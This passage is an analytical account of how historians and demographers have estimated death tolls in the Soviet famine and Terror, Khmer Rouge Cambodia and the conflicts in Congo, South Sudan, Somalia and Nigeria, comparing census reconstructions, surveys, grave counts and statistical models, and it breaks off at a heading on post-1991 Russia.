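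In Russia, the worst-hit areas were grain-growing regions. The Volga German republic lost 20.8 percent of its people, the Krasnodar area 14.1 percent and Saratov 13.2 percent, while the Western region near Belarus lost almost nobody. Levchuk and colleagues argue that losses were highest where repression was harshest, and that nationality may have been a key factor. That is consistent with the high losses among Germans on the Volga and in the Krasnodar area, where many Ukrainians lived. But both groups also lived in grain-growing regions, so the death rates alone can't show whether repression and nationality or grain farming better explains the losses.

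Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Levchuk and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because the famine there had different causes and took a different course. But Levchuk said at a news conference, reported by the Kyiv Post, that Kazakhstan lost 22.4 percent of its population and the Soviet Union as a whole lost 8.7 million people. Subtracting the deaths in Ukraine and Russia leaves about 1.4 million for Kazakhstan and all the other republics combined. The total of 8.7 million is higher than a 1990s estimate of about 7 million.

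### Why others counted 5 million or 2.6 million

Before the archives opened, the best-known estimate of famine deaths in Ukraine was 5 million, from the historian Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986). Vallin and colleagues explain that he projected the population growth of the 1920s into the 1930s and compared the result with the actual population. The 1920s were a poor baseline because fertility was unusually high, as couples had the children they had postponed during the First World War and the civil war. The birth rate was already falling before the famine.

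The assumed birth rate can substantially change an estimate of famine deaths. Ukraine had 1.22 million births in 1927 and 1.0 million in 1931, according to corrected figures. A projection that held births at the 1927 level would include about 560,000 children by the end of 1931 who were never born, and a demographer who treated the whole shortfall as deaths would count them as famine victims. Another historian, Stanislav Kulchytsky, used the same method as Conquest with a more cautious fertility assumption and estimated 3.5 million deaths.

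Vallin and colleagues' own estimate was much lower, at 2.6 million excess deaths. They projected that Ukraine would have had 35.5 million people in 1939 without the crisis, compared with 30.9 million in the census. They attributed 1.1 million of the missing 4.6 million to lost births, 0.9 million to deportation, and the rest to excess deaths.

The main flaw in Vallin and colleagues' estimate is that it relies on the archived census total of 30.9 million, and so counts as survivors the borrowed prisoners and other people who existed only on paper. Rudnytskyi and colleagues found that correcting the 1926 and 1939 censuses reduced Ukraine's population growth between them by about a million, which accounts for most of the gap between the two death tolls. They also found that Vallin and colleagues' annual figures imply a net departure of 1.4 million people in 1933. Rudnytskyi and colleagues put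 that year's net departure at 52,000, and they found no evidence of a mass exodus in a year when the government had closed Ukraine's borders to peasants. For both reasons, their estimate of 3.9 million deaths is better supported. It could still be slightly low, because the instructions for the 1939 census allowed some people who spent the night away from home to be counted twice, and nobody has found a way to correct for this.

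### Executions and camp deaths

Historians of the Terror needed access to police files to count executions, but they did not need a baseline, because executions are not part of normal mortality. Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993) published the first systematic figures from those files in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years*. The police recorded 681,692 executions in 1937–38, about half of the people convicted in police cases. Another 160,084 prisoners died in camps, labour colonies and prisons. The files list 799,455 executions from 1921 to 1953, so the great majority took place in 1937–38.

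Conquest had estimated 1 million executions and 2 million camp deaths for 1937–38. Olga Shatunovskaia, whose estimate Getty and colleagues also compare, gave 7 million executions. These estimates were too high, but the historian Roy Medvedev's figure of 500,000 to 600,000 executions was lower than the archival one.

Many of the high figures came from what Getty and colleagues call "guesses, rumors, or extrapolations from isolated local observations". Estimates of the number of prisoners were also too high. Conquest thought about 8 million people were in prisons and camps in 1938, but the police counted 2.0 million on 1 January 1939. The secret part of that month's census counted 3.1 million prisoners, including people exiled to special settlements, which fits the police count much better than it fits Conquest's estimate.

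The camps also released far more people than outsiders had supposed. Between 1934 and 1952, 5.4 million people left alive, including about 975,000 whom the army took during the war (Ellman 2002). A historian who knew only how many people entered the camps, and assumed that few came out, would have counted most of these people as dead.

Conquest did not accept that the archives had settled the matter. In *Victims of Stalinism* (1997) he agreed that the new totals for prisoners were broadly right, if incomplete, but accused the economic historian Stephen Wheatcroft of accepting official reports on deaths "for no apparent reason". Wheatcroft replied in *Victims of the Soviet Secret Police* that Conquest was rejecting a whole body of archival evidence in favour of hearsay. Wheatcroft is more convincing on executions. Conquest's estimate of 1 million would mean that the police left out about a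 third of the people they had shot, and they had no obvious reason to do so in figures compiled for their own superiors.

The figures for camp deaths are less reliable. Camp commanders had an interest in keeping reported mortality down, and could do so by releasing prisoners who were close to death. Those who died on the way home or soon afterwards were not counted in the camp's figures. The total of 160,084 deaths also excludes people in the special settlements, to which the state had deported peasant families. The figure for executions since 1921 covers only cases that the police started or investigated, and no agency kept a complete list of victims.

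Arrest totals can overstate the number of people arrested. Gulag.online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* notes that the police reports counted cases, not individuals, and that the police arrested some members of the old political parties four or five times.

Even with these gaps, the recorded camp deaths imply very high mortality. The number of people in custody rose from about 1 million to 2 million over 1937 and 1938, so 160,084 deaths is roughly 53 per 1,000 prisoners a year. Ukraine's death rate in the same years was about 18 per 1,000, even though its population included infants and old people, who were rare in the camps.

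Recorded executions and deaths in custody total about 840,000 for 1937–38. Tolts cites a demographic estimate that as many as 2 million people died in the Terror, as well as lower estimates. If the figure of 2 million is right, more than a million people must have died in exile, after release or in killings that the police did not record.

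## Cambodia, 1975–79: putting a range on a mass killing

Pol Pot's communist movement, the Khmer Rouge, governed Cambodia from 17 April 1975 to 7 January 1979. It drove people out of the towns, forced them to work, and executed former soldiers, officials and students, often with their families. Hunger, exhaustion and untreated disease killed many others. Roughly eight million people lived in Cambodia when the Khmer Rouge took power. Its rule caused about 1.9 million excess deaths, though the true number could be as low as 1.2 million or as high as 2.8 million.

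### No census for 36 years

Cambodia counted 5.73 million people in its 1962 census and did not hold another until 1998. Between the two, the country went through a civil war from 1970 to 1975, Khmer Rouge rule, a famine in late 1979, and large movements of people across the borders with Thailand and Vietnam.

A demographer has to separate deaths under the Khmer Rouge from earlier civil war deaths and from emigration. The civil war before Pol Pot's rule probably killed about 300,000 people or fewer, according to the National Research Council's *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* (2001). Most refugees left after his government fell. Treating the whole population shortfall between the early 1970s and the early 1980s as the Khmer Rouge's death toll would wrongly include both the civil war dead and the refugees.

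Early estimates of the death toll varied with the politics of whoever made them. According to Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror*, Pol Pot put the number at 800,000, the United States Department of State at 1.2 million, and the government that Vietnam backed after 1979 at three million.

The simplest calculation is in the historian Ben Kiernan's *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* (2003). He starts with 7.89 million people in April 1975, after subtracting 150,000 ethnic Vietnamese whom the Khmer Rouge expelled. He assumes that, because of the harsh conditions, births would have exceeded normal deaths by only about 1 percent a year, which gives an expected population of 8.21 million in January 1979. The demographers Judith Banister and Paige Johnson had estimated the actual population at 6.36 million, working back from a government head count in 1980. The difference is 1.85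 million deaths.

Banister and Johnson themselves estimated only 1.05 million excess deaths, from a Cambodian population they put at 7.3 million in April 1975. Using that population in Kiernan's calculation, with the same 150,000 expulsions, gives 1.08 million deaths, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the starting population.

Kiernan's higher starting figure has better support. In March 1976, after almost a year in power, the Khmer Rouge published a population figure of 7.74 million, which is hard to reconcile with 7.3 million when they took over. Kiernan also cites a confidential Khmer Rouge estimate of 7.33 million from August 1976 as evidence that the population was collapsing. The difference between the two Khmer Rouge figures would mean a loss of 400,000 people in about five months, roughly twice the average pace for the whole period, so officials may have reached them in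 different ways.

### Asking survivors about their relatives

Kiernan's other estimate, 1.67 million, rests on about 500 family interviews, most of them with refugees at the Thai border and about 100 in France. In such surveys, researchers ask people which of their relatives died and which survived. They calculate a death rate for each ethnic or regional group, multiply it by the group's 1975 population, and add the results. Stephen Heder, a political scientist, estimated 1.5 million deaths from about 1,000 testimonies. The demographer Marek Sliwinski estimated 1.84 to 1.87 million from 1,260.

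These were not random samples of Cambodians. A family that the Khmer Rouge killed entirely had nobody left to interview, while several surviving relatives could each report the same death. The Khmer Rouge often killed whole families, and this concentration of deaths makes both errors larger. Sliwinski's narrow range reflects only two alternative assumptions and does not account for these problems.

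The multiplication is a further source of error, as estimates for the Cham, a Muslim minority, show. The historian Michael Vickery put their 1975 population at 191,000 and their losses at 11,000 or more. Kiernan put the population at 250,000 and the losses at 90,000. Ysa Osman, who has written a book about the Cham under the Khmer Rouge, put them at 700,000 and 500,000 to 560,000. Their estimates of how many Cham were still alive in 1979 all fell between about 139,000 and 200,000, so they disagreed mainly about the 1975 population. Kiernan's population figure is the best documented. He projected it from a 1955 electoral roll, and it agrees with older counts in which the Cham made up about 3 percent of Cambodia's population, rather than the 10 percent that Osman's figure would require.

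The court that later tried Khmer Rouge leaders commissioned a demographic study. It put the toll at 1.75 to 2.2 million, including 36 percent of the Cham, 18.7 percent of ethnic Khmers and nearly all the Vietnamese who had remained (O'Toole 2010, *KRT releases demographic survey results*). The Cham and Khmer percentages are the same as Kiernan's, and the study drew partly on earlier academic work, so it probably does not confirm them independently.

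The new government's survey produced the highest toll, 3.3 million. In the early 1980s, its interviewers tried to question every head of household in the country. They did not allow enough for relatives in different houses reporting the same death. They then added bodies from exhumed graves, though relatives must have already reported many of these people.

### Counting graves

From 1995, the Documentation Center of Cambodia (DC-Cam), which began as a Yale University project, tried to map every mass grave in the country. Its teams looked for the ruins of Khmer Rouge prisons, questioned former prisoners and guards, and used satellite positioning to record the location of nearby burial pits. They estimated the number of bodies from exhumation records, skulls in local memorials, witnesses' accounts and the size of the pits. By the end of 1999 they had recorded 20,492 graves and an estimated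 1,112,829 victims.

The genocide researcher Craig Etcheson argues that nearly all these people were executed, because almost all the graves are close to prisons and witnesses at most of them described killings. He then uses estimates, based on other researchers' interviews, that executions caused about 30 to 50 percent of all deaths. If 1.1 million executions were a third of the total, more than three million people died.

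This calculation is weak even if the grave count is right, because Etcheson keeps Heder's 50 percent ratio while rejecting both of the numbers behind it. Heder had estimated 750,000 violent deaths out of 1.5 million. If the Khmer Rouge executed 1.1 million people, Heder missed about a third of the executions, and his ratio is unreliable too.

Kiernan objects to the grave count itself, because nobody has exhumed all the pits, counted the bodies and established how each person died. One survivor recalled that in Pursat province in 1976–77, people dug mass graves for those who had died of hunger and disease, while executions took place elsewhere in the forest. Etcheson accepts such uncertainties, and describes a site where the bodies came from a hospital and two prisons. But he thinks the total is more likely to be too low than too high, because teams entered zero when they could not make a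 confident estimate. In one district, a local chief claimed more than 100,000 victims and the team found about 250 skulls, but it entered zero victims.

The teams were not always so careful. In *Closing Order (Reasons)* (2017), investigating judges at the Khmer Rouge tribunal (ECCC) examined DC-Cam's 1997 and 1998 reports on Banteay Meanchey province. The 1997 report gave 2,000, 20,000 and 25,000 victims for a single site, and the 1998 report gave 4,000 to 5,000. Where witnesses disagreed, the summary table in the 1997 report used the highest number or a higher one. The judges found the victim numbers unreliable and did not use them. They ruled on only these two reports, but the same methods produced much of the national total.

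Etcheson expected the number of victims to rise, perhaps to 1.5 million, as teams reached the remaining districts. DC-Cam's *Mapping the Killing Fields* gives a final count of 19,733 pits for the survey, which ended in 2007. That is slightly fewer than the 1999 count, although the teams had since covered more of the country.

### Heuveline's 10,000 reconstructions

The demographer Patrick Heuveline used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the death toll in *The boundaries of genocide* (2015). He gave each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values and calculated the toll thousands of times, with a different combination of values each time. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen one value for each quantity and published a single toll.

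He used the same accounting identity as the reconstruction of Ukraine's famine, with 47 uncertain inputs. For some inputs he used a bell-shaped distribution, such as one centred on 3.2 percent for the share of people the 1962 census missed. For others he treated every value within a range as equally likely, such as 50,000 to 250,000 for deaths in the civil war.

Heuveline ran 100 projections of the 1962 population forward to April 1975, separately for each sex and five-year age group, with new random values for 18 inputs in each run. He also ran 100 projections backwards from the 1998 census to January 1979, using another 24 inputs. He then paired every version of the 1975 population with every version of the 1979 population, which gave 10,000 pairs. For each pair, he drew five more inputs, covering births, emigration and the timing of deaths under the Khmer Rouge, and calculated the excess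 deaths.

| April 1975 to January 1979 | Median | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths | 1.90 million | 1.20–2.76 million |
| Excess deaths as a share of the population at risk | 21.0% | 13.4–29.8% |
| Violent deaths | 1.09 million | 0.73–1.46 million |
| Lost births | 358,000 | 232,000–504,000 |
| Male life expectancy at birth | 8.1 years | 5.2–13.2 years |
| Female life expectancy at birth | 16.7 years | 9.3–31.6 years |

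The population at risk includes children born under the Khmer Rouge. Dividing the deaths by the 1975 population alone would give about 23 percent. The median toll averages about 70 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year over the period.

Historians often say that the Khmer Rouge caused one to two million deaths. That range contains only 60 percent of Heuveline's results, while the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million contains 69 percent. About one result in 200 is below one million, and about one in 170 is above three million. The 95 percent interval includes the estimates from Kiernan, Heder and Sliwinski, but excludes Vickery's 741,000, Banister and Johnson's 1.05 million and the government's 3.3 million.

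### What makes the interval so wide

Heuveline found no single input particularly influential, but together the inputs for the years before 1975 matter most. His 95 percent interval for the population is 7.62 to 8.75 million in April 1975 and 6.10 to 6.64 million in January 1979, about half as wide. He drew the two populations independently, and an error of one person in either changes the toll by roughly one death, so the 1975 population contributes about four times as much to the toll's variance. Much of the uncertainty about the 1975 population comes from the civil war, for which births, deaths and emigration are all poorly known.

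The interval also depends on Heuveline's judgement. After reviewing the sources, he chose deliberately generous ranges for the inputs, but another demographer could reasonably have chosen wider or narrower ones. He also assumed that the inputs vary independently, although a bad year can raise deaths, reduce births and drive people abroad all at once. He expects such links to have little effect over periods this short. The interval contains 95 percent of the simulations, but it is a fair measure of the real uncertainty only if his ranges are sound.

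### Killings, hunger and disease

Heuveline used the ages and sexes of the dead to separate violent deaths from the rest. Hunger and disease mostly kill small children and old people, and demographers have standard tables of deaths by age in very unhealthy populations. He attributed the excess deaths that did not fit these tables, mostly among men, to violence.

On this basis, violence accounts for a little over half of the excess deaths. It killed about 884,000 men and boys and 205,000 women and girls. The remaining 800,000 or so deaths were split almost evenly between the sexes, as one might expect from hunger and disease. The estimate for women killed by violence may be too low, because Heuveline set mortality from hunger and disease at the highest plausible level. At that level, it explained every excess death in one female age group, so any murdered women in that group were counted as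 victims of hunger or disease.

Survivors' reports give a somewhat lower share of violent deaths. Sliwinski's respondents attributed 36 percent of excess deaths to violence, and another 13 percent of the dead had disappeared or died of unknown causes. Counting some of that 13 percent as violent gives a total of 720,000 to 840,000 violent deaths. The tribunal's demographers estimated 800,000 to 1.3 million. DC-Cam's grave count is almost identical to Heuveline's median, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because any count between 0.73 and 1.46 million would have fallen within his interval.

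### Rummel's worldwide totals

In *Death by Government*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel (1994) estimated how many people governments had murdered in the twentieth century, a category of killing he called democide. His total was 169,198,000, including 2,035,000 for Cambodia. For each government, he collected published estimates rather than making new counts or reconstructions, used the low and high figures to form a range, and chose a value in between. He then added up these values.

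His Cambodian figure is close to Heuveline's median for all excess deaths and almost twice the median for violent deaths. It is therefore reasonable only if most deaths from hunger and disease under the Khmer Rouge count as murder. Whether to count such deaths affects the worldwide total far more for China, where tens of millions died in the famine of 1959–61.

Critics object that Rummel's sources are very uneven, and that he combined them without giving more weight to the better ones. An exile's guess can set the limit of a range just as a careful reconstruction can. The method can still give a reasonable answer. The lowest and highest published tolls for Cambodia are Vickery's 741,000 and the government's 3.3 million. Both estimates are poor, but their errors happen to cancel out at the midpoint, which is 2.03 million.

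The errors did not cancel out in Rummel's count of 61,911,000 victims for the Soviet Union. The famine of 1932–34 and all the executions in the police files for 1921–53 account for fewer than 10 million deaths. Many of the rest would have to be camp deaths, but most outsiders' estimates from before the archives opened put the camp population several times too high, and averaging them could not correct that shared error.

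When ranges are added up, the range for the total also depends on how the errors in the separate estimates are related, which a compiler cannot learn from a list of published figures. Suppose ten governments each killed between one and three million people, with a best estimate of two million. Adding all the low figures and all the high figures gives a range of 10 to 30 million. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so a range of about 17 to 23 million is enough. But if the sources for all ten exaggerate by half, the best estimate of 20 million is too high by almost 7 million, and the true total lies outside the narrower range.

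Researchers who use Rummel's data reply that no other collection covers so many governments in the same way, and that they need only rough magnitudes to compare kinds of government. This is reasonable for broad claims, such as that dictatorships kill far more people than democracies, which would hold despite large errors in individual cases. But it does little to defend the worldwide total, because the Soviet Union and Communist China make up 57 percent of it and a large error for either would change it substantially.

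## Congo, Somalia and South Sudan: estimating deaths where the state has collapsed

Demographers could estimate deaths in Cambodia by comparing censuses from before and after the Khmer Rouge. When war broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 1998, the country had not held a census since 1984 and had no working register of births and deaths. Somalia's last census was in 1975, and South Sudan registers almost no deaths. Researchers in all three countries have relied on asking samples of households who had died. Estimates for Congo by these researchers and their critics range from 200,000 to 5.4 million deaths.

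In the Congo war, the government and troops from Angola and Zimbabwe fought rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda. The parties signed a peace accord in December 2002, but fighting continued in the east. The state had been failing since long before the war. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, describe how public servants went unpaid for months or years under the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko, who lost power in 1997, while soldiers and police preyed on civilians.

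### How a household survey works

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran five mortality surveys in Congo between 2000 and 2007. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, a New York Times report that put the death toll at 100,000 prompted the first. The committee had already estimated 12,000 excess deaths in a single health zone.

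*Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, describes how they carried out the fifth survey. They picked 31 of the country's roughly 500 health zones at random, giving populous zones a higher chance, and added four that they had surveyed before. In each zone they chose 20 villages or streets, and in each village or street they chose a cluster of 20 neighbouring households. Sampling in clusters reduces travel, but neighbours tend to have similar experiences, so 20 households in one village provide less information than 20 scattered across a province.

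Interviewers asked who lived in each household and who had been born or had died there since January 2006. The questions covered a recall period of 16 months.

Monthly death rate = deaths / (living members + ½ deaths − ½ births) / months

The terms in brackets estimate the number of people alive halfway through the recall period. The interviewers counted 85,465 living people and 2,899 deaths. Without births or the weights that correct for uneven sampling, these counts give 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people per month. The published rate, which includes both, is 2.2. Coghlan and colleagues subtracted a baseline of 1.4, the average for sub-Saharan Africa, and multiplied by a population of 59.9 million and by 16 months. These rounded figures give about 770,000 excess deaths, but their region-by-region calculation gave 727,000.

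As in Cambodia, the survey could not include families in which everyone had died. Interviewers also found nobody home at more than a fifth of the households they approached, and went next door instead. A limited check in 2002 had found mortality 43 percent higher in households where nobody was home. If that was still true in 2007, the real death rate was about 2.4, and excess mortality was a quarter higher than reported.

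Respondents may raise the count by exaggerating to attract aid or by reporting deaths from before the recall period. *Users' guides to the medical literature* (Mills, Checchi and colleagues, 2008) describes a study in Iraq that attributed 500,000 child deaths to economic sanctions. When the researchers returned a year later and matched many of the same participants, they could identify only 15 percent of the excess deaths. Interviewers can also lower the count by hiding deaths, as one with close ties to the rebels did in Congo in 2001.

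A survey with few clusters is much less reliable, because one or two violent neighbourhoods can dominate the result. Spagat's *Estimating the Human Costs of War* compares two surveys of violent deaths in Iraq from March 2003 to the middle of 2006. The one with 47 clusters gave an estimate of 601,000 deaths, and the one with 971 clusters gave 151,000. The two estimates' 95 percent intervals do not overlap.

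### How the total for Congo reached 5.4 million

The committee's first two surveys covered parts of the five eastern provinces, and the last three covered the whole country. After each survey the committee added the new deaths to its running total, which rose from 1.7 million to 2.5, 3.3, 3.9 and 5.4 million. The last total covers August 1998 to April 2007. About 4.6 million of those 5.4 million deaths were in the eastern provinces, and 2.1 million came after the peace accord. No survey covered the 20 months from May 2004 to December 2005. Coghlan and colleagues filled the gap by averaging the death rates before and after it, which added 735,000 deaths to the total.

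Only 14 of the 2,899 deaths that interviewers recorded in the fifth survey were violent. Families most often gave fever or malaria as the cause. Children under five made up 19 percent of the sample but 47 percent of the dead.

### The dispute over the baseline

The Human Security Report, produced by a research institute at Simon Fraser University in Canada, rejected the International Rescue Committee's estimate of 5.4 million deaths in Congo. The report's director, Andrew Mack, told VOA (2010) that the committee had not carried out its first two surveys scientifically and had assumed a pre-war death rate that was much too low.

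Spagat argues that the first two surveys covered eight small areas that the researchers had not chosen at random, so they had no sound basis for applying the results to all of eastern Congo. He says they also gave too much weight to one tiny area with an exceptionally high death rate. The Human Security Report therefore discarded all the estimates for the period before May 2001.

For the later surveys, the committee assumed that without the war Congo would have had the sub-Saharan average of 1.5 deaths per 1,000 a month, later lowered to 1.4. The critics replied that Congo was unlikely to be average after decades of misrule. They proposed 2.0, the rate the committee had measured in western Congo, which had seen little fighting. The table applies several baselines to an observed rate of 2.2 and a population of 60 million.

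| Assumed baseline (deaths per 1,000 per month) | Excess deaths in one year |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 720,000 |
| 1.4 | 576,000 |
| 1.5 | 504,000 |
| 1.8 | 288,000 |
| 2.0 | 144,000 |

Raising the baseline death rate from 1.5 to 2.0 removes 71 percent of the excess. For May 2001 to April 2007, the same change lowers the toll from 2.8 million to about 900,000, with a 95 percent interval from −550,000 to 2.4 million. A negative value would mean fewer people died than would have in peacetime. Even with the committee's own baseline, the interval is wide, from 1.3 to 4.5 million.

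The critics also imagined Congo's death rate averaging 2.0 over the following ten years. According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), the committee's approach would then add another 5.8 million deaths to the estimate, while a baseline of 2.0 would add none.

The figure of 900,000 is often compared with the 5.4 million, but it leaves out the first 33 months of the war. The committee recorded its highest death rates in that period, 5.4 per 1,000 a month in the areas it visited. Death rates in those areas may have been unusually high, but leaving the period out amounts to counting no deaths in it.

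Coghlan and colleagues defend their baseline as cautious because UNICEF had put Congo's pre-war death rate at 1.2 and two other sources gave 1.25 for 1998. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) agrees, citing a rate of 1.3 from the 1984 census. But Kapend and colleagues give the rate from the same census as close to 1.6, and argue that it probably rose as the economy collapsed. The pre-war figures are too weak to show whether the baseline was cautious.

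The 2.0 baseline has problems too. Western Congo's death rate was not a normal peacetime rate, since its government was fighting a war and had lost much of the country. The critics also distrust the surveys that produced the 2.0 figure, because another large household survey found child mortality only about half as high. Halving the child deaths in the committee's fifth survey would lower the national rate to about 1.7 and the western rate to about 1.5, so the gap between them would hardly change.

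Comparing eastern Congo with the west is safer than using a continental average, although it misses any harm the war did in the west. In 2006–07, long after the war had formally ended, the death rate was 2.6 per 1,000 people per month in the five eastern provinces and 2.0 in the west. About 20 million people lived in the eastern provinces, so the difference amounts to roughly 190,000 deaths in 16 months.

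The Human Security Report also claimed that national death rates fall during most wars. A reply published by African Arguments objected that the report treated a war as ongoing in any year with at least 25 killings. In *Ensuring Health Statistics in Conflict are Evidence-Based* (2010), Mack answered with a count limited to wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which found that child mortality rose in only 5 percent of the years in which countries were at war. War may still have caused excess deaths in the other years, because child mortality has been falling in most poor countries and might have fallen faster in peacetime. A national average can also hide a large rise in one region.

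### Lambert and Lohlé-Tart's 200,000

The lowest estimate for Congo comes from Lambert and Lohlé-Tart (2008), two Belgian demographers who had checked the country's voter registration for the European Commission. In *Overmortality in Congo (DRC) during the 1998-2004 Conflicts*, they started from a 1956 population survey and the 1984 census, and applied published estimates of births and deaths year by year. The age and sex makeup of their estimated 2005 population closely matched that of the 25 million adults who registered to vote in 2005–06.

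Their reconstruction gives 7.7 million deaths from all causes in 1998–2004. If the war had caused 4 million of them, as many people then believed, life expectancy without the war would have been 60 years, but it was only about 43 in 1997 and had been falling since the late 1970s. This is a strong objection to the 4 million estimate if the total of 7.7 million is right. However, the committee's fifth survey implies about 1.6 million deaths a year, while the reconstruction gives 1.2 million for 2005, so the two sides disagree about total deaths as well as the baseline.

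The voter rolls cannot settle this, because nearly half the deaths in the committee's survey were of children under five. A child that young during the war would have been at most 12 at registration, so those deaths would not reduce the number of adults on the rolls. The death rates in the reconstruction also follow a smooth curve through estimates for about 1982, 1992 and 2002, which could hide a sharp rise lasting a few years.

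To estimate how many deaths the war caused, Lambert and Lohlé-Tart compared their reconstruction with a scenario in which life expectancy stopped falling in 1992. The difference was 406,000 deaths. They attributed 45 percent of these to the war because about that share of Congolese lived in the affected areas. After allowing for foreigners, they settled on 200,000. This assumes the extra deaths were spread evenly over the country. If they were concentrated in the war zones, the war's toll would be closer to 400,000.

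A state's decay can raise mortality without a war, as it did in Russia after 1991. In an appendix, Lambert and Lohlé-Tart calculate that if life expectancy in Congo had stayed at its 1977 level of 52 years, 6.1 million fewer people would have died by 2005. They blame most of these additional deaths on Mobutu's misrule. A toll of several million is thus plausible for three decades of decline, even if it is too high for the war.

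Kapend and colleagues estimate 1 to 1.9 million excess deaths for 1998–2007. They used the 1984 census and three household surveys that the committee had not run, and projected the population forward with and without the conflict. Their range is the best supported of the published figures because it avoids the non-random early surveys and the arbitrary division by territory. But they stress that their estimate also depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

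### Predicting deaths from conflict, food prices and disease

In South Sudan and Somalia, aid agencies had carried out hundreds of small surveys, mostly to measure malnutrition. Each covered one district or camp for a few months. *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality* (Checchi, Testa and colleagues, 2022) uses such surveys to estimate deaths in places and months that nobody surveyed.

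The researchers first collect the surveys and give less weight to those of poor quality. They then estimate the population of every district in every month, allowing for people who have fled. Next they gather monthly data on things likely to affect mortality, such as armed attacks, food prices, measles cases and vaccination. They fit a statistical model that relates these predictors to the death rates in the surveys, and use it to predict the death rate everywhere. Finally they run the model again with the predictors set to the values they would probably have had without the crisis.

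Excess deaths = (actual rate × actual population) − (no-crisis rate × no-crisis population)

They calculate this for each district and month and add up the results.

In the model for South Sudan, the death rate was 32 percent higher where, four months earlier, there had been at least one violent incident per 100,000 people in a month than where there had been none. It was 30 percent higher where there was measles and 19 percent higher after attacks on aid workers. These effects multiply, so a county with all three would have about twice the death rate of an otherwise similar county with none. The model also includes how much wheat flour a herder could get for a goat. If a goat bought 30 kilograms less, the predicted death rate would rise by 27 percent.

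Checchi and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to nine-tenths of the survey data and predicting the remaining tenth, repeating until they had predicted every tenth. In South Sudan the predictions were about 6 percent too low on average, and the 95 percent intervals contained 90 percent of the observed values. Estimates for a single county were much less precise, with an average margin of error about as large as the estimate.

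This tests only how well the model predicts deaths that occurred. Nobody can observe the death rate in a South Sudan without war, so the researchers have to use judgement to choose no-crisis values for the model's predictors. They can set a predictor, such as displacement caused by the war, to zero, use its average from before the crisis, or borrow a value from a similar region at peace. For South Sudan they mostly used averages from 2012–13, the last two years before the civil war. In Pibor county, where a separate conflict was already under way, they assumed fighting would have continued at its earlier levels. They also defined best and worst plausible cases to see how much the estimated toll changes.

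For South Sudan the method gave about 380,000 excess deaths over five years of war, half of them from violence. Total deaths were about 1.7 times what they would have been without the war. Because the rise was so large, the estimate depends less on the baseline than the one for Congo does.

The small surveys are less reliable. In *Monitoring Mortality in Forced Migrants*, Heudtlass, Speybroeck and Guha-Sapir (2015) found that 95 percent of the estimates in a database of more than 3,000 crisis surveys were too imprecise by a common standard. They also suspect that aid organisations, which depend on donations, publish high death rates more readily than low ones. But South Sudan's surveys probably missed many child deaths. Young children there appeared to die at about the same rate as the overall population, whereas in sub-Saharan Africa they normally die at more than twice the overall rate.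 Killings of adults could explain part of this, but Checchi and colleagues also suspect that families did not report some infant deaths.

### Somalia and northeast Nigeria

Somalia has been at war for three decades, so a scenario without conflict is not a useful baseline. Researchers estimate only the deaths from exceptional food crises, and their baseline includes the deaths that the war causes in an ordinary year. An earlier version of the method attributed 256,000 deaths, about half of them among children under five, to the famine of 2010–12, when death rates rose five- to eightfold.

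*Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) estimates 44,700 excess deaths for the drought of 2017–18. This assumes that without the drought, malnutrition, measles, malaria and fighting would have been at their typical 2014–16 levels. Under a more pessimistic scenario, the toll is 163,800. The main estimate corresponds to fewer than 2 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, so small changes in the assumptions alter it greatly. Unexpectedly, more malaria predicted fewer deaths. Rain might explain this, since it brings both mosquitoes and better harvests, but the result means that the predictors cannot be read simply as causes of death.

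The choice of scenario mattered even more in northeast Nigeria, where the government has been fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram. Checchi, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality among populations affected by armed conflict in northeast Nigeria*, estimate 908,100 deaths from all causes between April 2016 and December 2019. Of these, 490,900 were excess deaths in their main scenario, but only 85,400 were in the scenario assuming the highest plausible death rate without the conflict.

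The model for Nigeria has no direct measure of violence. It predicts deaths using data on people's livelihoods, the number of aid organisations, vaccination and the price of maize, which rose partly because of nationwide inflation. This may be why it estimates higher death tolls for two neighbouring states than for Borno, where most of the fighting took place.

### Why the share of violent deaths varies

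| Crisis | Excess deaths | Share due to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1998–2007 | 5.4 million (disputed) | Less than 10% of all deaths |
| Somalia, 2017–18 | 44,700 | About 5% of all deaths, including accidents |
| South Sudan, 2013–18 | 380,000 | About 50% of excess deaths |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.9 million | A little over 50% of excess deaths |

The percentages are not fully comparable, because violence makes up a smaller share of deaths when the total includes ordinary deaths. The ratio of indirect to violent deaths also depends on the baseline death rate. In Congo in 2006–07, violence killed about 0.009 people per 1,000 a month. A baseline of 1.4 deaths per 1,000 a month gives about 90 indirect deaths for each violent one, and a baseline of 2.0 gives about 22. In South Sudan the ratio was about one to one.

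Part of the real difference comes from how healthy people were before the war. Where infections and malnutrition are already common, losing a clinic or a harvest can kill many people. Checchi and colleagues suggest that this is why indirect deaths dominate in many poor countries, while injuries probably account for most excess deaths in wars such as those in Syria and Ukraine. Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because South Sudan is also very poor, yet many surveys there recorded high death rates from injury. Men also died more often than women, which fits a war with much direct killing. Aid may have limited the indirect deaths, since people in protection camps died at about half the rate of people in farming communities with otherwise similar conditions.

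The period counted also matters, because disease and hunger usually outlast the fighting. In eastern Congo, violence caused about a tenth of deaths in the first two surveys, but 1.5 percent in 2003–04 and 0.6 percent in 2006–07. Spagat describes a similar pattern in Darfur, in western Sudan, where deaths from violence fell much faster between 2004 and 2008 than deaths from diarrhoea.

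## Russia after 1991: deaths when institutions fail without war or famine

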